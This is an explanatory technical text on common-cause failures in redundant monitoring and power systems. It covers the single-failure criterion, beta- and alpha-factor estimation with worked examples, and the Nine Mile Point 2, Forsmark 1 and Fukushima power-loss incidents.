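A software system can fail even when every part works as its designers intended. For example, a logging program might discard minor entries when it is overloaded, while a monitor treats a lack of entries as a sign that all is well. An analyst looking for broken parts may well overlook this problem because nothing has broken. The NRC says that FMEA and fault trees "have not proven effective in identifying all systemic causes" in digital control systems. Its researchers have been studying a newer method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unwanted interactions as well as failures. The NRC describes STPA's advantage as potential, so for now it is better to add STPA to the older methods than to replace them with it.

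### A checklist for support systems

Most overlooked shared components are in support systems, which every channel needs but instrument drawings seldom show. The analyst should go through the list below separately for each channel, write down the actual switchboard, server or person it depends on, and then compare the answers.

| Support | What to trace |
|---|---|
| Power | Follow each feed back past its battery to the switchboard and the generator. Two battery units can hang from one breaker. |
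| Cooling | Find out what cools the room and whether it has backup power. Recorders running on batteries can overheat after the fans stop. |
| Network | Include switches, firewalls and the service that turns names into addresses. An alert about a network fault may have to cross the same network. |
| Clock | Find out where each recorder gets the time. If one shared source jumps, both records will agree with each other and both will be wrong. |
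| Credentials | List the login service, the keys and the expiry date of each certificate. Responders can't open a log if the outage has also taken down the service that checks their passwords. |
| Storage | Check whether the two copies are on one disk array or in one account. A full disk or a mistaken deletion can cost both. |
| Software updates | Find out who can change each channel, and whether a change reaches both on the same day. |
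| People who answer | Follow the alert to a named person with a working phone and a way into the building. Two alarms that ring one sleeping engineer are not redundant. |

Each support depends on other things. The network switch needs power and cooling, and the technician who restarts the cooling may need the network. The analyst should trace these dependencies until reaching something that both channels share, or something whose loss the owner is willing to accept, and should record where the search stopped. Sometimes the dependencies lead back to the system being monitored, a common problem in software that a later section covers.

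The last two rows of the checklist are easy to neglect because they cover ways monitoring can go down without anything breaking. Vesely and colleagues describe a system whose hardware has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a month, but which technicians switch off for five minutes every month to check it. Five minutes out of 720 hours is about one part in 10,000, so the maintenance makes the system unavailable about 100 times as often as the faults do. A monitoring team that restarts both collectors together for every update has the same problem. It can avoid most of this downtime by updating one collector and checking that it works before updating the other.

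Tracing also needs people from every team involved. One of the handbook's authors had worked as a young draftsman on plans for minesweepers, where separate groups drew the hull, the wiring and the plumbing, each working only on its own area. When somebody combined the drawings for the gyro room, they showed that a drain from the toilet on the deck above would keep the door from opening properly.

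For a large system, the handbook suggests doing part of the search by computer. The analyst labels every component with its manufacturer, its location, the people who maintain it, its energy source and its sensitivity to hazards such as heat, flooding and dirt. A program then picks out each minimal cut set whose members all share a label. In the pressure example, it might find that sensor A and link B are both in a basement that floods, which is hard to see on a diagram that shows the two paths side by side. Someone still has to judge which matches are dangerous, and the handbook calls that the hardest and slowest part.

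### What the criterion leaves out

The single-failure criterion is deterministic. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) defines deterministic regulations as those that assess safety without considering how probable events are. Such a rule treats a fault that occurs every month the same as one that occurs every thousand years. It also sets no minimum reliability for the redundant parts. Two fully independent paths that each failed one time in three would satisfy it, even though the plant would lose its record one time in nine.

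Single-failure analysis still involves probability, because analysts must judge which failures are credible. The NRC's *Application of the Single Failure Criterion to NuScale Power* (2019) quotes a 1977 staff paper that limited the analysis to components with "a credible chance of failure". Under that policy, the staff had generally excluded simple check valves, which let fluid flow in only one direction, from the analysis because long experience showed that they rarely failed.

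NuScale, a company designing a small reactor, wanted similar treatment for a new spring-operated valve that had to close quickly to stop the emergency cooling valves from opening too early. The company argued that the design was inherently reliable. NRC staff answered that the valve was more complicated than a check valve, had no operating history and might have to work in flashing steam. They calculated that if one of these valves failed, the fuel could exceed its thermal limits. In July 2019 the NRC's commissioners sided with NuScale and told the staff to review the design without assuming that the valve would fail to close. Applying even this apparently mechanical rule can therefore depend on an argument about likelihood, made with less data than a proper risk estimate would require.

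The criterion also largely excludes shared design defects. The NRC treats these separately, even though the legal definition counts several failures from one occurrence as a single failure, which seems to cover a bug that stops two identical recorders at the same moment. The introduction to Appendix A calls separately for designers to consider systematic, simultaneous failures of redundant equipment. The NRC's *CCF Criteria Summary* places a single malfunction within the design basis, where engineers must analyse it with pessimistic assumptions, and a digital design defect beyond the design basis, where they may use realistic ones. Two recorders with the same faulty software can therefore satisfy the single-failure criterion, and whether anybody looks for the fault depends on other rules.

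### A floor, or something better

The criterion has remained in use for half a century despite these objections, mainly because it is easy to check and makes engineers look for weaknesses. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"* (2005) says that searching for the worst single failure has led to systematic study of design weaknesses and, generally, to robust designs. An inspector can prove without failure statistics that a design violates the criterion by finding one component whose failure defeats the function.

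The same letter says that the criterion has not always made systems reliable enough, and names common-cause failures, losses of support systems, equipment damaged because it was in the same place, and multiple human errors. The NRC had already added separate rules for some of these, including one on losing all AC power. Nuclear Engineering International makes a similar criticism about Fukushima, where the tsunami was a common cause that overwhelmed defences based on the criterion.

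Redundancy can also be a waste of money. When NRC staff used risk models to test redundancy in different systems, its effect on the frequency of core damage varied by a factor of about 100. Removing it raised the risk greatly in some cases and made almost no difference in others.

*Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Alternatives to the Single-Failure Criterion* (2005) offered three ways to use this kind of information. The first would let a plant drop sufficiently rare sequences of failures from its accident analysis, provided that their combined frequency was also low. The second would relax redundancy for systems that matter little to safety. The third would set a reliability target for each safety function, stricter for more frequent events, and let the plant meet it with any suitable mix of redundancy and diversity.

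The third option, a reliability target, is the most attractive because it specifies what people want from redundancy, but it is also the hardest to enforce. The advisory committee noted that somebody would have to decide what counts as violating the target. Compliance is also hard to show by testing, because an owner needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that a channel fails less than one time in 1,000. An owner who can't run that many tests has to rely on a model, which the regulator then has to check.

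The committee and the staff agreed in 2005 that it was too early to choose. The work became part of a wider plan to rewrite the reactor rules around risk, and in 2007 the commissioners accepted a staff recommendation to defer it. An industry-led project later revived the idea in a method for reactors not cooled by ordinary water. The method uses risk assessment to consider single and multiple failures together, and NRC staff wrote in 2019 that it would make the single-failure criterion unnecessary for those designs. The July 2026 proposal would let plants deviate from the General Design Criteria without an exemption. Those criteria include single-failure requirements, so the proposal could also loosen them for other designs.

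Most organisations that build monitoring systems have much less failure data than a nuclear plant. The criterion is a good minimum for them because it requires only an accurate list of what each channel depends on. Fault-tree estimates are more useful for choosing among designs that already meet the criterion. An owner who uses a probability estimate to justify keeping a known single point of failure should support it with test results or operating experience, as NRC staff demanded of NuScale.

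## Estimating common-cause failure

The fault-tree calculation for the pressure record assumed that the sensors and links fail independently. To correct the calculation, an analyst has to estimate how often a single cause disables both channels. Nuclear engineers have collected data on such failures since the 1980s. The estimates are rough, but they can still show that a second or third channel adds much less reliability than it seems to.

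### Root causes and coupling factors

*Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (Pickard, Lowe, and Garrick, 1988), usually cited as NUREG/CR-4780, set out a framework that the NRC developed further in NUREG/CR-5485 (1998). Both guides distinguish the root cause, which is the basic reason a component failed, from the coupling factor, which is what the components have in common that exposes them all to that cause.

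Suppose the calibration procedure for a chemical tank's two gauges contains a wrong reference height, and a technician follows it on both gauges one morning, so both read 20 centimetres low. The wrong number is the root cause, and the shared procedure, technician and morning couple the gauges. Correcting the number prevents only this error, but having two people calibrate the gauges in different weeks from separately checked documents will also catch many errors that nobody has thought of yet.

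| What the channels share | How one cause can reach both | One way to weaken the link |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Both sensors have a seal that hardens with age | Use a second sensor with a different kind of seal |
| Place | A burst pipe sprays both cabinets | Put the cabinets in different rooms |
| Maintenance | A technician leaves both sensors' isolation valves shut | Have someone else service the second sensor |
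| Time | Two batteries from the same delivery wear out in the same winter | Replace one of them early |

The failures also have to overlap in time. If one battery dies in January and somebody replaces it before the other dies in March, the plant has a working battery throughout.

The NRC's common-cause failure database, which INL maintains, applies a similar test. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) states that an event counts only if the failures are close enough in time to make it uncertain that the equipment would do its job. The database also leaves out failures that began in equipment outside the component's boundary. If a dead switchboard takes down two recorders, the switchboard belongs in the fault tree as a separate item. Figures from the database therefore cover only the shared causes that remain after someone has traced the power, cooling and network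 dependencies.

From 2006 to 2020, shared design was the most common coupling factor in the database, followed by maintenance and environment. In events where every component in the group failed completely, environment was the most common.

### The beta-factor model

The simplest model uses one number, the beta factor (β), which is the share of a component's failures assumed to affect its redundant partners at the same time. If a component fails at rate λ, it fails alone at rate (1 − β)λ and together with its partners at rate βλ. To estimate β, an analyst needs to know only how many component failures occurred and how many of them were shared.

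Take a monitoring channel that fails at a rate of 0.00001 per hour, or about once in 11 years. The failures are hidden, and a technician tests the channel every 730 hours, which is about once a month. By the earlier formula for hidden failures, the channel is unavailable for this fraction of the time:

λT/2 = 0.00001 × 730 / 2 = 0.00365

Now add a second, independent channel, which the technician tests on the same day. At a time t after the test, each channel has a chance of about λt of being dead, so the chance that both are dead is about (λt)². Averaging this over the interval gives:

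(λT)²/3 = 0.0073² / 3 ≈ 0.000018

The true average is a third higher than the 0.000013 found by squaring 0.00365, because the two channels' chances of being dead peak together, just before the next test.

If β is 0.05, shared failures add another term:

βλT/2 = 0.05 × 0.00365 ≈ 0.00018

The independent term shrinks slightly, to 0.000016, because 5% of each channel's failures are now counted in the shared term. The total is about 0.0002, eleven times the estimate that assumes independence, and shared failures account for 92% of the total.

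A third channel looks extremely valuable if the failures are independent, because the formula becomes (λT)³/4. The beta-factor model gives a very different answer:

| Channels, any one of which is enough | Time without a reading, if independent | Time without a reading, if β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 32 hours a year | 32 hours a year |
| Two | 9 minutes a year | 1 hour 44 minutes a year |
| Three | 3 seconds a year | 1 hour 36 minutes a year |

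The third channel saves eight minutes a year. The figure of three seconds is not credible, and a supplier who quotes a similar figure has almost certainly left out shared causes.

### Allowing for causes that spare some channels

The beta-factor model is too pessimistic about the third channel, because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every channel. A real cause may disable two and spare the third. The multiple-Greek-letter model allows for this by adding more parameters. β becomes the chance that whatever disabled one channel also disabled at least one other. Given that it did, γ is the chance that it disabled at least two others, and larger groups need δ and further letters. If Q is the unavailability of one channel, then for three channels:

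- one particular channel is down alone: (1 − β)Q
- one particular pair is down from a shared cause: ½β(1 − γ)Q
- all three are down from a shared cause: βγQ

The ½ is there because each channel belongs to two pairs.

Ma and Kvarfordt give an average γ of about 0.4 across all the failures they classify as occurring in operation. With that value and β still at 0.05, all three channels are down from a shared cause for 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.00365 = 0.000073 of the time, or about 38 minutes a year. The third channel therefore removes more than 60% of the loss, which is worthwhile but far less than the 180-fold reduction calculated by assuming independent failures.

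All of this assumes one surviving channel is enough. If two of the three channels have to agree before anybody acts, a cause that disables any two of them makes the system fail.

To estimate γ, an analyst has to know how many channels each shared event disabled. Plant records list events, so the alpha-factor model uses those directly. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, define α<sub>k</sub> as the share of failure events in which exactly k components of a group failed:

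α<sub>k</sub> = n<sub>k</sub> / (n<sub>1</sub> + n<sub>2</sub> + … + n<sub>m</sub>)

Here n<sub>k</sub> is the number of events that disabled k components, and m is the size of the group.

Suppose pairs of sensors have had 98 single failures and 2 double ones. There were 100 events, so α<sub>2</sub> is 2/100, or 2%. But those events involved 102 failed sensors, of which 4 failed together, so β is 4/102, or 3.9%. For a pair, the conversion is:

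β = 2α<sub>2</sub> / (α<sub>1</sub> + 2α<sub>2</sub>)

Confusing beta with α<sub>2</sub> causes an error of nearly a factor of two. The mistake is easy to make because Ma and Kvarfordt's tables list the "beta" for a pair as equal to α<sub>2</sub>, a convention that suits channels tested at different times.

### What testing can and cannot do

Shortening the test interval T reduces the shared term in proportion to T and the independent term in proportion to T². If the technician in the example tests both channels every 365 hours, the total falls from 0.0002 to about 0.000095. In the beta-factor model, this is a much bigger improvement than adding the third channel, and it is probably cheaper. But each test takes a channel out of service for a while, and the person testing it may leave it wrongly set. If the same person makes the same mistake on the other channel, testing becomes a shared cause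 of failure.

The plant can get almost the same benefit without any extra tests by staggering them. The technician tests channel A at the start of the month and channel B in the middle. Each channel still gets one test every 730 hours, but one of the two gets a test every 365 hours. A cause that has disabled both now stays hidden for half as long on average, and the plant has a reading again once the technician repairs the first channel. The shared term falls to:

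βλT/4 ≈ 0.00009

The independent term also falls, to five-eighths of its previous value, because the two channels no longer reach the end of their test intervals at the same time. The total halves, to about 0.0001. A technician who finds channel A dead should check channel B at once, because otherwise the plant may run on a single channel for another two weeks.

This halving explains the convention in the tables. With staggered tests, an analyst can multiply Q by α<sub>2</sub>, which already includes the benefit of staggering, or use the true β with T/4. Multiplying Q by α<sub>2</sub> and then halving the result would count the benefit twice.

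Some shared weaknesses never appear when a technician tests one channel while the other is running. Channel A may take its clock signal from channel B. Two battery chargers may each work well alone but trip their common breaker when they start together after a power cut. If the technician checks both gauges against the same faulty reference, both will pass.

Such weaknesses can dominate the total because they accumulate. Suppose the monthly test can't reveal one in ten of the shared failures in the example. These failures occur at a rate of only 0.00000005 per hour, but over ten years nothing clears them. Their average contribution is:

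0.00000005 × 87,600 / 2 ≈ 0.0022

That is eleven times the total for everything else. Halving the interval between tests would not reduce it. The owner needs a different test, perhaps one that cuts the normal supply to both channels at once while temporary instruments monitor the plant.

### Getting β from a checklist

An owner with no failure records can estimate β by scoring the design. The best-known method is in Annex D of IEC 61508-6, part of the IEC's general standard on electronic safety systems. The annex is guidance and covers only hardware failures.

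An assessor answers questions under eight headings: separation, diversity, complexity and experience, analysis of past failures, procedures, training, control of the environment, and environmental testing. One question is whether different people maintain the channels at different times. Each measure in place earns points from a table. X points are for measures that work better when equipment tests itself, and Y points are for measures that self-testing doesn't affect.

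For failures that self-tests can't detect, the score is S = X + Y. For failures they can detect, it is S<sub>D</sub> = X(Z + 1) + Y, where Z ranges from 0 to 2 and is higher when self-tests are frequent and thorough. Z is included because a shared cause such as overheating seldom disables both channels at the same moment, so if a self-test reports the first failure quickly, somebody may be able to act before the other channel fails.

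The 2010 edition converts the score as follows:

| Score | β for logic equipment | β for sensors and actuators |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to just under 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to just under 70 | 2% | 5% |
| Under 45 | 5% | 10% |

Suppose two sensors earn 20 X points and 30 Y points. Their score for undetected failures is 50, so β is 5%. With a Z of 1.5, the score for detected failures is 20 × 2.5 + 30 = 80, and β is 2%.

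These values are for a pair of channels. For three channels, the standard halves β if any one is enough and multiplies it by 1.5 if two must work.

The points come from engineering judgement. β also changes abruptly between score bands, so two sensors that score 69 get a β of 5%, and one more point reduces it to 2%. An assessor whose design narrowly misses its reliability target has an incentive to find that point. The answers to the questions are probably more useful than the score, because each "no" identifies a coupling that the owner could remove.

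### What plants have recorded

Ma and Kvarfordt based their estimates on failures at US nuclear plants from 2006 to 2020. The last column below shows α<sub>2</sub> converted into β for a pair tested at the same time.

| Equipment and failure | Shared events | Independent failures | α<sub>2</sub> | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-intake screens clog in extreme conditions | 8 | 18 | 15.3% | 26.5% |
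| Batteries fail to operate | 1 | 25 | 1.43% | 2.8% |
| Battery chargers fail to operate | 2 | 165 | 0.83% | 1.6% |
| Diesel generators fail to start | 1 | 153 | 0.83% | 1.6% |
| Diesel generators fail to keep running | 3 | 182 | 1.38% | 2.7% |
| All equipment, failures on demand | 43 | 2,189 | 1.35% | 2.7% |
| All equipment, failures in operation | 55 | 2,105 | 2.17% | 4.2% |

The 0.05 in the worked example is therefore a little pessimistic for average nuclear equipment. It would be far too low for intake screens, because a storm that fills the water with debris affects every screen at once.

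The estimates do not equal the raw ratios of events because the analysts weight each event and combine the data with a starting estimate, called a prior, drawn from many kinds of equipment. Batteries show how this works. The prior for a pair is equivalent to having seen about 22.9 events, of which 0.47 were double failures, giving an α<sub>2</sub> of 2.05%. The database holds one shared battery event, in a group of four. Its published weights fit a case in which two batteries had deteriorated and each had an even chance of failing when needed, so the chance of a double failure was a quarter. An arbitrary pair from the group of four would be those two batteries one time in six. The event therefore counts as 0.25/6, or about 0.04, of a double failure. After the analysts scale the 25 independent failures to a group of two, the estimate is:

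α<sub>2</sub> = (0.469 + 0.042) / (22.9 + 12.9) ≈ 1.43%

Over 90% of the numerator comes from the prior. The battery data alone would give 0.3%.

The 2020 update appears to be the latest as of December 2026. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* page lists it as current, and Ma and colleagues wrote that the next update, using data from 2011 to 2025, would come in 2026. They plan to use separate priors for pumps, valves, strainers, generators and everything else, because these types differ widely. The prior for strainers, for instance, is two to three times the general one.

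### How far to trust the numbers

Shared failures are rare and becoming rarer. The database has 164 events for 1997–2001 and 13 for 2017–2020. Having fewer events makes the estimates less reliable, and Ma and colleagues say analysts may need a new method to keep producing meaningful figures. The 90% interval for α<sub>2</sub> for batteries already runs from 0.006% to 5.4%. For check valves that leak, the estimate fell from 10.4% in the 2015 update to 1.1% in the 2020 update because all seven shared events had dropped out of the count and the analysts had adopted a lower prior.

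The counts also depend on judgement, because the person coding an event has to decide how likely a deteriorated battery was to fail and whether two faults had the same cause. If that person had given each battery in the battery event a 90% chance of failing instead of 50%, the data alone would have implied an α<sub>2</sub> of about 1%, three times as high as with 50%. The published estimate would have risen only to about 1.7%, because it also depends on the prior.

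The estimate also depends on which plants are included. The first version of the 2020 update counted plants with only one turbine-driven pump in their auxiliary feedwater system, where two such pumps can't fail together. When Ma and Kvarfordt removed those plants, only five remained, and they had no recorded failures to start. The estimate for failing to start rose from 0.57% to 2.05%, which is the prior.

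A more basic difficulty is that a β estimated from one design may not apply to another. The plants in the database generally keep redundant safety equipment apart, as their regulations require, which partly explains their low figures. Two recorders in one rack lack that separation, so the same low β can't be assumed for them. The update also contains no estimates for instrument channels. For missing equipment, Ma and Kvarfordt recommend using the prior, so an analyst assessing two pressure sensors would start from an α<sub>2</sub> of 2.05%, with a 90% interval from 0.006% to 8%.

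There is even less evidence on software. In fiscal year 2024 the NRC asked INL to explore whether plant experience could yield such estimates for digital control equipment, but INL had not finished the study as of July 2026. Ma and colleagues say that when one digital fault disables several different systems, the analyst should model the dependency explicitly instead of covering it with a factor like β. It makes sense to treat a bug that would stop two identical logging programs on the same input the same way, by entering it in the fault tree as a single point of failure.

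An average β is also likely to be too low for an incident, because it mixes ordinary wear with events such as floods. Ma and colleagues estimated α<sub>2</sub> separately by cause. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, it is about 1.1% overall but 3.5% when the cause is environmental. In the earlier example of two channels in a room that might fill with steam, half of each channel's failures coincided with the other's, so β was 0.5. For a known hazard, it is better to estimate directly how likely the second channel is to fail in the conditions that disabled the first.

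Risk analysts answer these objections by pointing out that leaving β out of a calculation amounts to setting it to zero, the one value known to be wrong. The NRC reports that, in its assessments of deficiencies in plant performance, the increased potential for common-cause failure often contributes substantially to the risk. An estimate can also be too high, and the NRC acknowledges that uncertainties in these models could distort decisions in that direction. If β is much too high, all designs look about equally bad, and the owner sees little reason to add a third channel.

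The importance of the uncertainty in β depends on the decision. With two channels tested simultaneously, shared failures add more than independent ones to the time both channels are down whenever β exceeds 2λT/3, which is about 0.005 in the worked example. If the true β is between 0.01 and 0.1, both channels are down for between 0.00005 and 0.0004 of the time, or 3 to 21 times the estimate that assumes independence. Anywhere in that range, the owner should work on the couplings between the channels before buying more reliable sensors. But an owner who has promised a regulator that both channels are down less than 0.0001 of the time can't support that promise with a β taken from a table, because the promise holds if β is 0.01 but fails if it is 0.05.

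## Supplying backup power

In the fault tree for the pressure record, most of the risk came from one shared power supply. Nuclear plants power their instruments from several sources, but those sources can fail together. In one of the clearest cases, a disturbance lasting a fifth of a second triggered the failure.

### From the grid to the gauge

A control-room gauge normally runs on electricity from the grid or the plant's own generator, which reaches it through transformers and switchboards. If both sources fail, diesel generators start and feed the switchboards. This typically takes about ten seconds, which is long enough for a computer or display to shut down. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keeps the equipment running from a battery until the diesel generators take over.

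Nine Mile Point 2, a reactor in New York State, had UPS units of a common design, which NRC (1991) described in Information Notice 91-64:

```
Switchboard, 600 V AC
  -> rectifier, about 140 V DC   <- 125 V station battery joins here
  -> inverter, 208/120 V AC
  -> instruments                 <- or directly from the maintenance supply, 208/120 V AC
```

The rectifier converts alternating current (AC) to direct current (DC), and the inverter converts the DC back to AC with a steady voltage and frequency. While the rectifier is working, its higher voltage keeps the battery from discharging. When the rectifier stops, the battery supplies the inverter without any switch moving.

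The maintenance supply bypasses the inverter, so the instruments can keep running if the inverter fails or is being serviced. A control circuit switches between the two feeds and also needs power. All of these parts belong in the fault tree, because a second diesel generator does not help a gauge whose inverter has shut down.

### Safety-grade power and station blackout

Class 1E is the label for the safety-grade electrical equipment that a plant needs in an emergency to shut down the reactor, cool it and contain its radioactivity. Owners must prove that this equipment can withstand accident conditions. *10 CFR 50 App A* requires the onsite power supplies, including the batteries, to work despite a single failure. It also requires two physically independent circuits from the grid, although both may pass through the same switchyard.

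The most important accident-monitoring instruments run on Class 1E power, as IEEE 497 requires, but many of the displays crews use every day do not.

A station blackout is the loss of all AC power to a plant's switchboards, from both the grid and the plant's own emergency generators. NRC's *Item A-44* traces concern about blackouts to numerous reports of diesel generators that failed to start or keep running. The NRC's definition does not include the loss of AC power that station batteries supply through inverters, so a plant can meet the definition and still have working instruments.

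The US regulation *Loss of all alternating current power* (10 CFR 50.63) requires a nuclear plant to withstand a blackout for a specified time and recover from it. The owner proposes the time based on four factors: how many emergency AC sources the site has, how reliable they are, how often the grid is likely to fail and how long it will probably take to come back. For most US plants, the time came to four or eight hours. The batteries and other support systems must have enough capacity for the whole period. If tests show that an alternate AC source can power the shutdown equipment within 10 minutes, the owner doesn't have to analyse how the plant would cope without one.

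These factors cover the electricity supply but not how long the crew will need a reading, so the owner has to plan separately for instruments that must keep working beyond the blackout period.

### Nine Mile Point 2: half the voltage for a fifth of a second

At 5:48 a.m. on August 13, 1991, Nine Mile Point 2 was at full power when one phase of its main transformer failed. The generator, turbine and reactor tripped, and the plant's electrical loads switched automatically to a transformer fed by the grid. The voltage on phase B inside the plant fell to roughly half its normal value for about 12 AC cycles. Five of the plant's eight non-safety UPS units stopped delivering power.

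According to the NRC, the control room lost its alarms, the display of control-rod positions, the process computer and the computer that summarised the plant's safety status. The feedwater controls, the radio and paging systems and some of the lighting also failed. Some recorders froze at their last values, so those for average reactor power still showed 100% after the reactor had shut down.

The crew found other evidence of the shutdown. Meters on the back panels still worked and showed that reactor power had dropped. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Event Analysis* (1991) adds that the operators checked that the shutdown circuits had lost power, as they should in a shutdown, and that the tank receiving water displaced by the rods was full.

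Without rod positions, the crew could not directly confirm that every control rod was inserted. They therefore had to enter the procedures for a reactor that has failed to shut down, according to Taylor's (1992) NRC memo, *Staff Actions Resulting from the Investigation of the August 13, 1991, Incident*. These procedures gave them extra tasks and restricted how they could control water level and pressure. At the same time, they had to determine which instruments still worked. They had never trained for a loss of all alarms, either by itself or during a reactor trip.

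The owner, Niagara Mohawk, declared a site area emergency, the second-highest of the four US emergency classes. The plant had no procedure for recovering a lost UPS, so operators relied on experience and closed the bypass breakers by hand. Power returned to the instruments 34 minutes after the trip, and the reactor reached cold shutdown after 13 hours. Two relief valves had opened early in the event, but the staff did not discover this for about four hours, according to a plant review filed with Oak Ridge National Laboratory's analysis. By then, an inspection that the plant's licence required within two hours of such an opening was overdue.

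### Why five units failed and five survived

The plant had power throughout the event. Niagara Mohawk's *Safety Assessment Report of 8/13/91 Site Area Emergency Event* (1991) states that the Class 1E switchboards stayed live from both grid connections and that none of the emergency diesels needed to start. The station battery could also have fed the five inverters if the inverters' control circuits hadn't shut them down.

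Those circuits normally drew their power from phase B of the maintenance supply, the phase that dipped. A relay was supposed to switch them to the inverter's output if the maintenance supply failed. *Investigation of Shutdown of UPS Systems* (1991), by the units' manufacturer, Exide Electronics, shows how a partial loss of voltage could defeat this arrangement. The small power supplies for the control circuit stopped regulating properly below 96 volts, but the relays released at between 78 and 25 volts, depending on the unit. Exide estimated that the dip took the voltage from 120 to about 50, so a relay could keep the circuit connected to a supply too weak to run it.

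Small rechargeable batteries inside each unit should have covered the fifth-of-a-second dip. Their voltage was 0.6 volts instead of 18, and the NRC reports that their electrolyte had dried out. Each control circuit shut down its inverter and tried to switch the instruments to the maintenance supply. The transfer failed because the voltage there deviated by more than the permitted 10%, so the same dip cut off both of the instruments' power feeds.

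The dead batteries were a latent failure. The units had an alarm for a discharged control battery, but it responded to the voltage on a line that the ordinary power supplies normally held at 20 volts, so it would probably not have sounded whatever condition the batteries were in. The lamps that should have shown why each unit had tripped were reportedly dark, so Exide Electronics had to find the cause by elimination.

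Exide attributed the failure solely to the dead batteries and blamed their condition on Niagara Mohawk's maintenance. Exide had installed the batteries in 1984 and recommended replacing them at least every four years. With new batteries, the units worked normally in tests. The NRC found that the preventive-maintenance section of Exide's manual did not mention the batteries, although another section gave the four-year interval. Taylor adds that even four years was too long given the heat in the cabinets.

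The NRC also found a fault in the wiring. If the control circuits had normally run on the inverter's output, with the maintenance supply as their backup, they would have had continuous power and the instruments would have stayed on. Exide was already wiring its new units that way. Niagara Mohawk obtained a manual in 1985 that noted the importance of the change, but Exide had not specifically told the company about it.

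Exide had a commercial interest in its explanation, and its report recommends newer Exide equipment and an Exide service contract. Still, either good batteries or better wiring would probably have prevented the loss. Better wiring is the better remedy because it works even if someone forgets to replace the batteries. Niagara Mohawk rewired the units and also began replacing the batteries every year.

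The plant had ten UPS units, including the safety-grade ones. The five that survived, three non-safety and two safety-grade, all ran their control circuits from DC through a converter. The vulnerable wiring was therefore present in every unit that failed and in none that survived, whatever their safety grade. An average beta factor of a few per cent would not have helped predict this, but someone tracing each control circuit's power source on a drawing could have found the weakness.

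The NRC concluded that the reactor was safe at all times and that the two safety-grade units would have powered the necessary instruments in an accident. Oak Ridge made a preliminary estimate that such an event would have a 1.4 × 10<sup>-5</sup> chance, or about one in 70,000, of leading to core damage. That estimate does not include the extra mistakes people might make with less information, which are the main way losing a display can cause harm.

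Taylor also reports that many other plants power the rod-position display from a single source, usually a non-safety one, and that losing that source may trip the reactor. A single failure could then shut down the reactor and prevent the crew from seeing whether all the rods had gone in.

### Forsmark 1: two out of four

Safety-grade supplies can also fail together. On July 25, 2006, a switching error during work in the high-voltage switchyard at Forsmark 1, in Sweden, caused a short circuit. The plant disconnected from the grid, and its internal voltage dipped and then rose to about 20% above normal.

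Forsmark had four redundant safety trains, each with the same type of battery-backed AC supply. In two of the trains, the overvoltage tripped both the rectifier and the inverter, so power from the working batteries could not reach the AC equipment. All four diesel generators started, but two did not connect to their switchboards because their speed-measuring circuits depended on the failed AC supplies. The control room lost some of its displays, and the crew connected the two diesels by hand after about 22 minutes.

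This was a partial common-cause failure, which the plain beta-factor model leaves out. Two trains were enough to cool the reactor. But nobody had designed the four supplies to respond differently to an overvoltage, so the owner had no good reason to expect two of them to survive another overvoltage.

A backup generator can depend on the same battery that is meant to supply power until the generator starts. At Forsmark, the generator needed the battery-backed supply in order to connect, so the failure of that supply also disabled the generator.

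### Fukushima Daiichi: losing direct current

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the grid, and its diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators and switchboards. It also disabled the DC supplies at units 1 and 2, and their shared control room lost nearly all its lights and gauges. The US definition of a station blackout had not included this loss of battery power.

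The loss of DC power also affected the isolation condenser at unit 1, a cooling system that needs no pumps. The circuit that detected broken pipes in the condenser was designed to close the condenser's valves if the circuit lost power. The lamps showing the valve positions had also gone out, and for hours the site's managers believed the condenser was still cooling the reactor.

Workers collected batteries from cars and buses and wired them to the gauges' terminals. Two 12-volt batteries in series provide the 24 volts that many instruments need. At 9:19 p.m. a water-level gauge on unit 1 started working again and showed water 20 centimetres above the top of the fuel. Later analysis indicates that the water had dropped below the top of the fuel about three hours earlier. The gauge had power but read too high, probably because the water in its reference pipe had boiled away. When workers recalibrated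 a gauge in May, it showed the water more than five metres below the top of the fuel.

Improvised power is still worth planning for, because the crew had no better way to get a reading. But instructions for connecting a spare battery to a gauge should also list the conditions in which the gauge is likely to be wrong and a second measurement to compare it with. The batteries at unit 3 were not flooded, and operators kept some instruments there running for more than a day by switching off nonessential equipment.

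The simpler question about the fuel pools was whether they still held water. No working gauge could show the water level in unit 4's pool, which contained a full reactor core's worth of recently used fuel. On March 16 the NRC's chairman told Congress that the pool was dry, but a helicopter crew saw water in it the same day.

### What the rules require after Fukushima

In March 2012 the NRC issued order EA-12-051, which required US plants to install reliable level instruments in their fuel pools. The instruments had to distinguish three water levels: the level needed for normal cooling, the level needed to shield a person standing beside the pool, and the level near the top of the fuel at which operators could no longer delay adding water. Each pool needed a primary and a backup channel, and permanently installed channels needed separate power supplies. Every channel also needed a connection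 for power from outside the plant's own AC and DC systems, such as a portable generator or replaceable batteries, and had to stay accurate without recalibration after switching power sources.

That month the NRC also began to consider changing the blackout rule, 10 CFR 50.63, in *Station Blackout* (2012). It eventually left that rule in place, and its *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) made the post-Fukushima requirements permanent in a separate regulation, 10 CFR 50.155.

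The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* requires owners to plan for losing all AC power and normal access to cooling water at the same time. Unlike 50.63, it sets no fixed number of hours, and the plans must keep the fuel cooled until the plant has recovered enough not to need them, or indefinitely with outside help. The regulation also requires a reliable way to monitor each fuel pool's level remotely, until five years after the fuel in it was last used in a reactor. The NRC withdrew EA-12-051 on September 9, 2022, because the regulation had replaced it. The regulation covers the instruments in one sentence and doesn't address their power supply, so the detail is now in guidance such as NRC's *Wide-Range Spent Fuel Pool Level Instrumentation* (2015), a draft of methods the staff would accept.

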